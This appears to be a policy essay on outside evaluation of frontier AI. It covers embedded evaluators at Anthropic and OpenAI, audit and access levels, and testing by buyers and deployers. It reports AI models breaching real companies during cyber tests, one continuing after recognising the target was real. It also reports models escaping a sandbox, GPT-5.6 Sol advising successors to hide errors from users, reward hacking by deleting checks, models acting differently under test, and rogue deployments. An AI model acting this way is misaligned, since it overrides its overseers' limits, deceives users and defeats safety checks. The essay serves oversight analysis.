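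Developers also want to control what evaluators publish. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*) that, as recently as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch them work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

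Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods and conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it would redact confidential information but was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

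Existing contracts can be stricter. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers, which require testers to get its written approval before publishing their research. The agreements treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, along with anything a tester discovers by using those models. A tester who found a serious fault in a model that OpenAI never released would therefore need OpenAI's permission to tell the public.

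Such a rule protects trade secrets, but it can also hide the reasons for a risk. Suppose a new training method makes a model more capable but also teaches it to conceal its reasoning. The developer has a commercial reason to keep the method secret, but an evaluator may need to describe it to explain the danger. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that such cases can lead to arguments and redactions.

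Secrecy rules may also affect what employees tell evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, but OpenAI disputed this.

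On-site access removes much of the need for a choice between secrecy and inspection. By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, Reuters reported. Customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture remained off limits. Anthropic was developing three tiers of access:

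| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First, which includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio | Enough for a narrowly defined investigation | Anthropic must approve it |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge redactions in public |
| Third, which includes METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

This arrangement answers most of the objection about leaks. Anthropic already trusts its own staff with the same systems, and six more people on company hardware add little risk. The restriction on publication in the first tier is harder to justify as a security measure, since Anthropic can protect its secrets in the other two tiers by redacting them. Anthropic says the restriction exists because new evaluators need time to learn how its models operate and to build a working relationship.

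### Tests that reached real companies

In a cyber evaluation, a model attacks a simulated network, and someone has to make sure it cannot reach a real one. This is harder when two organisations share the work, because each may assume the other has blocked access to real networks.

Anthropic discovered such a failure in July 2026. Irregular, a security evaluation company, had been running capture-the-flag exercises with Claude models for Anthropic. The prompts described the exercises as simulations with no internet access, but the test machines were online. In six runs, three models entered the systems of three real organisations (Hamit, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The earliest incident was in April.

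Kumari reports in *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests* that Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with its evaluation partner. The prompts also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag, and one fictional target had the same name as a real company. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), Anthropic said neither it nor Irregular had known about the open connection until July.

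The transcripts contained evidence of the break-ins, but Anthropic began looking for it only after OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs. It halted its cyber evaluations on 23 July, found all three incidents the next day and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

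By then, the models had obtained login credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. Malicious software that one of them had published ran on 15 real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was probably real, but an internal research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Hamit reports that Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an "operational failure" than an alignment failure, because it had wrongly told the models they could not reach the internet.

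A defender of internal testing could argue that one organisation should control the prompt, the network and the monitoring, which would have prevented the misunderstanding with Irregular. But Irregular was Anthropic's testing partner, so the misunderstanding is weak evidence against evaluators who commission and run their own tests. Anthropic promised to monitor transcripts more closely and check its partners' infrastructure more strictly, and said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

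In-house testing did not protect OpenAI either. Kumari notes that its models broke into Hugging Face while working on an internal cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI had isolated the test environment, but the models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI models also gained access to Australian and Canadian government computer systems. A developer's larger security staff may make accidents less likely, but these cases do not show that internal tests are safer than outside ones.

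### How few outside evaluators there are

Even with perfect access, outside evaluators currently have too few people to take over most of the work. METR had 20 employees in 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. By October 2026 it had fewer than 50 full-time staff, CNBC reported, while the leading AI companies employed thousands of people and had raised tens of billions of dollars. Placing six people at each of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would require 24, about half of METR's staff.

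Evaluators are raising money quickly. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, more than five times the $13.6 million it received in contributions in all of 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how models perform on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. Even so, Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability lab at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the network of evaluators was "not robust enough right now".

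The shortage is a good reason for developers to keep doing most of the routine testing. It is a weaker reason for leaving the final judgement to them, because a small team can examine the few results on which a release depends without repeating every test. Researchers with the necessary skills can also leave developers to work on evaluation elsewhere. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was a researcher at OpenAI for three years and left in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop evaluations. Others could follow her, but evaluators would have to compete with developers to hire them.

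## The case for independent evaluators with deep access

A small outside team can check the results a release depends on, but only if the developer lets it see how staff produced them. Several organisations that study or test frontier models want much more of this access. They include METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), whose executive director, Miles Brundage, is first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. They think outsiders should verify the developer's claims, not take over all of its testing, and that verification requires access close to an employee's.

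### Why publishing more would not be enough

Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more about a developer's tests and safeguards would not give outsiders good grounds for trust. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep many of the important details secret, and it takes an expert to interpret them. For example, publishing exactly how a biological-weapons filter worked would also inform people trying to get past it. But a public report without such details rarely shows how staff ran a test, whether the result would hold elsewhere, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

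An auditor can get round this problem by reading the confidential material and publishing a conclusion that people without access can rely on. Financial auditors already work this way.

The auditor also has to be free to choose what to measure. An outsider who only reran the developer's tests would repeat any mistake in the tests' design. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to set their own measures and to adjust the scope of an audit when new problems emerge. The company could correct factual errors but would have no say over the conclusions. They write that developers currently grant inside access usually under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

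### What an auditor can conclude at each assurance level

The four AI Assurance Levels grade how much confidence an audit can give. To see how they differ, suppose a developer says that an automated monitor reviews everything its AI agents do inside the company and alerts staff to any attempted sabotage.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies largely on what the company supplies and mainly judges one system. The auditor might read a description of the monitor, test it on staged sabotage attempts, and report how many it caught. The auditor would be taking the company's word that staff use this monitor and that it covers every agent.

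At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole company. It might read the alert logs, interview the engineers who respond to alerts, and look for teams whose agents run without the monitor. It could then say whether the company detects and handles sabotage, if the logs are complete and the engineers are honest.

At AAL-3, the auditor would check for itself more of what it accepts on trust at AAL-2. It might compare the alert logs with records of computing use to see whether any agents are missing from the logs. A company determined to deceive the auditor could still succeed. Only at AAL-4 could the auditor rule out deception on any point that matters, which here would mean ruling out forged logs and hidden copies of the model.

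Brundage and colleagues want AAL-1 to be the baseline across frontier AI and the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They also call for research and pilots on the two upper levels, which are not yet feasible. An audit at AAL-2 protects well against carelessness and wishful thinking inside a company, but less well against fraud.

Audit conclusions also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when they no longer hold. For instance, a report on the monitor might lapse when the company gives its agents a new tool. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as safety culture, and return after a major release or a serious incident. Automated checks would cover things that change faster.

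### How much access an evaluation needs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that "deep access" can mean: access to the model, information about the model, and time.

They count an evaluator as having black-box access even if it can read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal values, such as log-probabilities, which give the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything, including the ability to retrain the model.

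Log-probabilities help testers measure rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who asks 100 times has about a 1% chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, the tester can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for the model to produce it.

With information from the developer about its internal results and safeguards, an outside evaluator can search for gaps instead of repeating tests that the model has already passed. Time is often the scarcest of the three. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the longest assessments in the taxonomy take more than 20 working days. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model and find errors in their own methods.

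Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three access levels:

| Level | Model access | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a deployment decision that depends on the results |

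They believe these levels match three standards in the EU code of practice, which requires "appropriate" access without explaining what that involves. The access levels describe what an evaluator receives, whereas the AALs describe how much confidence an audit can give. An evaluator with white-box access to a model might still not know whether the company follows its own safety policy.

Deeper access should make evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous capability or exaggerate one. It also takes up the developer's staff time and creates security risks. For example, an evaluator with access to log-probabilities may be able to work out a model's size. Attackers can also target evaluators. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

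### What a test of the finished model misses

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why such access is too late and too narrow.

A model can do harm while only the developer's staff are using it. Apollo gives the examples of a misaligned model that starts a rogue deployment, running inside the company but outside the developer's control, and one that tries to poison its successor. The attack on Hugging Face is a real case of harm before release, and an outsider who tested only the version meant for customers would have started after the damage was done.

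Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to a warning. An evaluator with only a copy of the model cannot see these procedures. A final test can also be misleading if the model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently.

Apollo Research therefore proposes training-run assessments, which it defines as in-depth analyses of the later stages of training that lead up to a release. Evaluators would look at intermediate checkpoints, the training tasks, records of the model's attempts at them, the rewards it received, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

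A hypothetical case shows what such an assessment could add. A developer trains a coding model by rewarding it when its programs pass a set of checks. Halfway through, the model starts to delete the checks it cannot pass. Staff notice and penalise the deletions, which then stop. The model may have learned to solve the problems honestly or to cheat in a way staff don't notice. An evaluator who tests only the finished model might see the same good behaviour in either case. One who can also compare checkpoints and read training records can look for new forms of cheating that appeared when the deletions stopped.

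UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and rule-breaking from users. Apollo Research reports that its joint work with OpenAI also showed that, as reinforcement learning (training by reward) went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader preferred over what users asked for.

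These findings are good evidence that someone should examine training, but weaker evidence that it has to be an outsider, since OpenAI discovered and published Sol's behaviour itself. The argument for outsiders depends on the fact that readers cannot know whether OpenAI found worse things that it did not publish. Apollo also has an interest in this argument, because it intends to carry out training-run assessments.

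### AEF-1 and the September letter

An evaluator that negotiates alone with a developer may accept poor terms to get any access. Common minimum terms would strengthen its position. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, covering access, independence and transparency. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. Charnock and colleagues note that the standard requires enough technical access to assess the particular characteristics under evaluation, so the access needed depends on the claim. Black-box access may be enough to find out whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but not what data the developer trained it on. Charnock and colleagues also note that the standard does not specify when each kind of access is necessary.

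In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies bring outside evaluators inside, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, and promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 18 September more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with five conditions for making such arrangements credible:

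1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never make a payment depend on their findings.
2. Companies embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can redact only through a time-limited process, to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
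4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, including through lawsuits, and evaluators have funding that would survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff. Customers' sensitive data can stay off limits.

The letter's signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. People from METR, Transluce, SecureBio and AVERI also signed in a personal capacity, and some of their employers stood to receive the access the letter requested. The letter describes embedded evaluation as a complement to wider public transparency and access for other researchers.

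### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in October, comes closest to meeting the fifth condition. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describe the agreement's terms. Transluce sets out its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms for publication in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

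| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models try to subvert the measures that keep them under control | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for reward |
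| Systems seen | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Relevant code, data, training results and checkpoints, for agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models with their raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues who work on alignment | Staff selected by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers approved by OpenAI |
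| Redactions | Narrow categories only | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| If they disagree | METR can question redactions in public | Apollo can explain in public how redactions affect its conclusions | Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and to a board committee |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, which is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report and needs permission to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Anthropic was also working on an agreement with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, covering adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended.

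OpenAI's agreement with METR covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR can sample checkpoints, training records and alerts from OpenAI's monitors, and it sets its own priorities within agreed limits. They have also agreed in principle on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will analyse training runs to help find and correct faults. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI's own researchers are the "primary audience" for that work, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He is probably right, so Goodfire's role should not carry the same weight as an audit.

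Apollo's terms include an unusual rule that it cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says that staff switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the logs. If it found nothing and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it makes interviews much less useful for events that left no record.

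Transluce's agreement has the most serious limit on publication. Its staff will study at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, but they cannot publish results about such models. If that model deceived its overseers, the public would not learn of it from Transluce. This restriction goes well beyond the redactions the September letter would allow, and it applies to internal models, which Apollo considers especially important to examine.

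The restriction does not apply to OpenAI's board. The Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive Transluce's complete findings, and Transluce can raise concerns with it directly. That meets the letter's condition on contact with boards. Transluce can also ask for more access during the pilot, and it will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI supplies the computing, devices and workspace.

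Parts of these agreements provide less depth of access than they seem to. Apollo's model access is described as the ability to send queries to checkpoints, and Transluce's includes reading raw chains of thought. Both would count as black-box access on Charnock and colleagues' scale. The agreements are new mainly because they give evaluators more time and more information, such as the rewards a model received in training. Transluce's six weeks is several times longer than the few days that outsiders had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

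### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise

Critics quickly compared OpenAI's terms with Altman's words. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She added that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff message one another. An engineer may raise doubts about a test there that never reach a formal report, so an evaluator without Slack access may not know whom to ask.

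Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each assessor different terms. Mother Jones' parent company has sued OpenAI, which is a reason for some caution, but part of the article's case rests on OpenAI's own announcement, where OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had said that outside researchers would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

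OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would get "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

Judging by the published terms, OpenAI has not yet given evaluators employee-like access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, even though it has good reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. The argument about missing standards is also weak, because the AI Evaluator Forum had published both AEF-1 and the five conditions before OpenAI signed, and Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its terms. A month earlier, METR's agreement with Anthropic had shown that a developer could offer much more access.

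OpenAI's better defence is that this is a first phase. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a fuller assessment that has broader and deeper access, though they have not settled the details. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and the choice of evaluators, but he notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He reads this as a possible retreat from a much stronger promise.

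OpenAI does better than Anthropic on the letter's second condition, which calls for several evaluators with different expertise. OpenAI has brought in four organisations to study different questions, while METR is so far the only one in Anthropic's top tier. If METR overlooks a risk at Anthropic, there is no other outsider with similar access who might notice it.

The rules on conversations with staff have become more sensitive since OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn. The company cited breaches of its policies on sensitive information, while two of the three said they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Both accounts could be true, because an employee who gives an evaluator confidential information without permission may breach such a policy. If so, it matters a great deal who grants permission.

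Under Apollo's agreement, an employee who is not on the approved list can approach the evaluators, but Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The company would therefore know about the contact before a worried engineer could explain the problem. After the dismissals, some engineers would probably stay silent. OpenAI can reasonably say it needs to know who is sharing its secrets, but an evaluator who hears mostly from people the company has selected is much less likely to discover what the company overlooked or would prefer to hide.

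### Turning access into evidence

Even full access would not show that a model is safe. Evaluators still have to find the relevant records, understand them and test alternative explanations, and a company can open its systems without giving them enough time for that work.

The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had rare access to records of the incident, but they could not read most of them themselves. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI first gave two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit two days on site. The company then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident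 or missing key details.

Answering a narrower question can take much less work. According to METR's list of publications, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Two people can attack a monitor and see whether it raises an alarm. Apollo is to assess a broader claim, that no model has tried to subvert its controls during months of internal use. That requires searching far more material, and finding no attempts would prove much less than a direct test of a monitor.

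The agreements are even weaker evidence. A hospital choosing a model in November 2026 could learn from them who would look inside each company and where those people could not look. METR had already published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November, but Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI would not end until January 2027, and Apollo's four months would last until at least March.

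## The case for testing by the buyer or deployer

A hospital that had to choose a model in November 2026 could not wait for Apollo's or Transluce's findings, and those findings would not show how the model handles the hospital's own patient notes. Supporters of testing by buyers and deployers start from this gap. The organisation that will use a model knows the job better than the developer does and bears much of the loss if the model does it badly.

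American bank regulators make a similar argument about the statistical models that banks use to price loans or spot fraud. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other agencies in April 2026, warns that similar models at two banks may present different risks, and that a sound model can still be very risky if a bank misapplies it. A developer's general tests cannot measure that risk, because the developer does not know what each customer will do with the model.

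### A sepsis model in Michigan

Epic Systems makes the record-keeping software that many American hospitals use. Hundreds of hospitals also adopted its model for scoring inpatients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic told customers that the model's area under the curve (AUC) was between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

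In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran Epic's sepsis model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays and got an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. It still raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

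Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. The objection may be fair, but it supports testing by deployers, because a hospital has to test a model on its own patients to tune it to them.

A model can also look better than it is when a test counts alerts that come after the doctor has recognised the illness, which are too late to help the patient. Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024) that the Epic model's AUC was 0.87 when they counted every prediction during a hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

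The same model did some good in a Cleveland emergency department, where Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues ran a randomised trial (*Critical Care Medicine*, 2022). When doctors and pharmacists saw the model's alerts, patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours without the alerts. A hospital that read only the Michigan results might have turned down a useful tool.

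Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Neither Michigan study tested that version, so their figures apply only to the older one. A hospital that buys the new version needs a new test. If it trains the model locally, no other hospital will have exactly the same model.

### Investigating an AI company before buying it

A company that buys a whole AI business can investigate much more than a hospital that buys a tool. For example, a travel insurer might want to acquire a start-up whose model decides customers' claims.

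The insurer first decides how much to investigate. In *Digital Diligence*, written for lawyers who advise on acquisitions, Tobey, Fulton and Darling (2025) recommend a full review of AI systems and practices for an acquisition and a narrower one for a minority investment. They also ask how much of the target's value depends on AI, and whether the target develops models or deploys someone else's. If the start-up has built its product on another company's model, the insurer has to find out what would happen if that company raised its prices or withdrew the model.

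The start-up then opens a data room, a secure online store of documents for the buyer's team. Tobey and colleagues would look there for test results, audit reports, internal risk assessments and summaries of the training data. They treat missing documents as a finding, because a company with no record of testing may never have established that its model works. They also recommend interviewing the engineers, who can explain known failures that the documents omit. Reed Smith advises buyers to also ask for test logs and internal messages about the model's behaviour, to check whether the seller has disclosed everything.

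Many buyers don't prioritize this kind of checking. KPMG's *The AI blind spot in M&A* reports that 66% of dealmakers discuss technical or AI debt (accumulated shortcuts that will cost money to fix later) when they plan a deal, but only 33% make it a priority to investigate it before the deal. KPMG sells such investigations, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap.

The insurer next needs proof that the start-up owns what it is selling. Reed Smith's *AI deals, no illusions* warns that a company may have to delete a model if it obtained the training data unlawfully. In 2021, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The insurer would therefore trace each dataset to a licence or consent. It would also check that employees and contractors had signed over their rights, and that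 licences for any outside weights or data would survive a change of owner.

Once ownership is settled, the insurer can rerun the start-up's benchmarks. If the start-up says its model decides 96% of claims correctly, the insurer can ask for the test set, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model, and try to reproduce that figure. It should then test the model on a few thousand of its own past claims, which the start-up has never seen. If the model scores 96% on the start-up's set and 88% on the insurer's, it may have been trained on the start-up's set, or the insurer's claims may be harder to decide.

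Adversarial tests come last because they usually need the most access. Reed Smith suggests looking for hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) and for signs that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The firm wants the parties to agree beforehand how to protect the seller's secrets, how bad a result must be to have consequences, and what those consequences will be. Without that agreement, the insurer could find a hidden trigger a week before closing and then have to argue over whether it may withdraw.

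Signing and closing may be months apart if regulators have to approve the deal. In guidance published in June 2026, the law firm Katten points out that the target might retrain its models, change its datasets or alter its safeguards in the meantime. The insurer could then test one model and receive another. Katten recommends that the contract cover such changes and require the buyer's consent to those that matter. The insurer could also record a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and check at closing that it still matches.

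Reed Smith recommends that buyers continue testing after an acquisition, with code scans, data audits and security tests within 60 to 90 days of closing, while they can still make a claim for any problems the tests reveal.

### Turning test results into contract terms

A seller's claim that its model is "accurate" gives a buyer little basis to sue. Katten advises defining the dataset, the benchmark, the testing period and the tolerated error rate, and excluding failures caused by customers' misuse or the buyer's later changes. The travel insurer might have the start-up promise that its model will wrongly decide no more than 4% of 5,000 claims that the insurer samples from the past year. If the model's true error rate were 4%, chance would seldom move the result by more than about half a percentage point, so a result of 6% would clearly breach the promise.

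| Term | How it protects the buyer | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The seller states a fact and owes damages if it is false | The buyer has to prove that it was false and show the loss |
| Special indemnity | The seller covers losses from a named risk, such as a copyright claim over training data | The seller may have no money left to pay |
| Escrow | A neutral agent holds back part of the price to meet later claims | The agent may have released the money before a fault appears |
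| Price adjustment | The price falls by an agreed formula after a bad result | The formula needs a fault that someone can measure |
| Right to withdraw | The buyer can leave after a sufficiently bad result | The parties may disagree about whether the result was bad enough |

Under a price adjustment, the insurer and the start-up might agree to cut the price by $3 million for each percentage point of error above 4%, so a 6% error rate would save the insurer $6 million. For data and copyright claims, which can take years to appear, Reed Smith recommends a separate escrow lasting 18 to 24 months. The insurer might pay $80 million, leave $8 million of it with the escrow agent, and draw on it if a photographer sued over images in the training data.

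In deal law, a buyer "sandbags" when it learns before closing that one of the seller's warranties is false, completes the purchase anyway, and then claims damages for the breach. This differs from sandbagging by a model, which means hiding its abilities. Delaware courts have generally been willing to allow such claims by buyers. In New York, a buyer may lose its claim if the seller itself disclosed the problem before closing, unless the buyer expressly kept its rights. Many contracts include a clause that settles whether the buyer can still claim.

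A contract that bars claims over faults the buyer knew about gives the buyer a reason not to test. If the buyer tests the model and finds a hidden trigger, it has to renegotiate or withdraw, because it cannot complete the deal and claim later. If it never runs the test, it keeps its claim. Reed Smith tells buyers to expect insurance against false warranties to exclude known issues, which creates the same incentive. The contract can instead preserve the buyer's claims whatever it knew, but the insurance exclusion would still discourage testing.

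### Inspecting a model without taking it

Sellers have a good reason to limit what buyers see. As the economist Kenneth Arrow explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), buyers cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it without paying.

Suppose a developer has found a way to train models at half the usual cost and offers to sell the method to another company for $50 million. Both companies might gain from the sale, but neither can arrange it safely. If the developer explains the method first, the other company can decline the offer and use the method anyway. If the developer keeps the method secret, the other company has to pay for something it cannot judge.

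A buyer can judge a model's weights by running them, without receiving a copy that it could keep without paying. The seller can load the model into a secure environment, on its own computers or those of a neutral host, where the buyer's staff run their tests and take away only the results. They could even examine the model's internal activations there. The buyer's test questions also need protection, because a seller that saw them beforehand could train the model to pass. A neutral host can keep the weights from the buyer and the questions from the seller.

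This does not work for training methods, because a person who has read an explanation still knows it afterward. The buyer can send a clean team whose members have agreed not to work on competing models, perhaps for a year if the deal fails. The team could report that the method works and uses only licensed data without explaining how it works. That protects the seller reasonably well, but the people best able to judge a training method are often those the buyer most needs for its own models, so it may have to send less qualified people.

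Delaying part of the payment gives the buyer time to see how the product performs. In an earn-out, the seller receives some of the price only if the product meets agreed targets after the sale closes. Katten describes earn-outs tied to technical milestones as common in AI deals, though the contract has to specify what happens if key staff leave or the new owner changes the product. Otherwise, the seller may lose that payment because of decisions it did not make.

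### Nate and the purchases made by hand

Sellers can also use secrecy to hide that they have nothing to protect. American prosecutors allege that this happened at Nate, a start-up with a shopping app, and in April 2025 they charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, set out the allegations in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. Saniger is presumed innocent unless a court finds him guilty.

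Saniger, who raised more than $40 million, allegedly told investors that Nate's AI could complete purchases on any shopping site without human help, except in a few unusual cases. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that he claimed a success rate of 93% to 97%. Prosecutors put the actual automation rate at "effectively zero percent". They say hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre entered the orders by hand, and that Nate later added simple bots of the kind Saniger had said it did not use.

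According to the prosecutors, Saniger repeated his claims while investors were carrying out due diligence. The SEC (2025), the American securities regulator, has brought a parallel civil case. It alleges that he also staged product demonstrations in which engineers and others secretly completed the orders. Holland & Knight (2025), another law firm, describes an allegation that he told engineers to stand by for investors' test purchases.

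If these allegations are true, the investors watched tests that the seller could prepare for. They could have learned more by placing several thousand orders without warning, since a sudden rush would slow a call centre far more than software. Prosecutors also say Saniger restricted access to a dashboard showing Nate's automation rate and told people the data was a trade secret. Arrow's problem did not justify this, because nobody can copy a product from its success rate. A buyer who is refused such a figure can propose that a clean team read it, and can treat a second refusal as a reason to leave.

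The Nate investors were buying shares rather than the whole company, and minority investors usually get a narrower review, so their case is weak evidence of how well acquirers test. The SEC's complaint shows why a seller may gain from a deception even when it is bound to come out. It alleges that Saniger sold about $3 million of his own shares to an investor in June 2021, a year before a news report cast doubt on Nate's technology and the company failed to raise more money.

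### Testing a model that its developer can change

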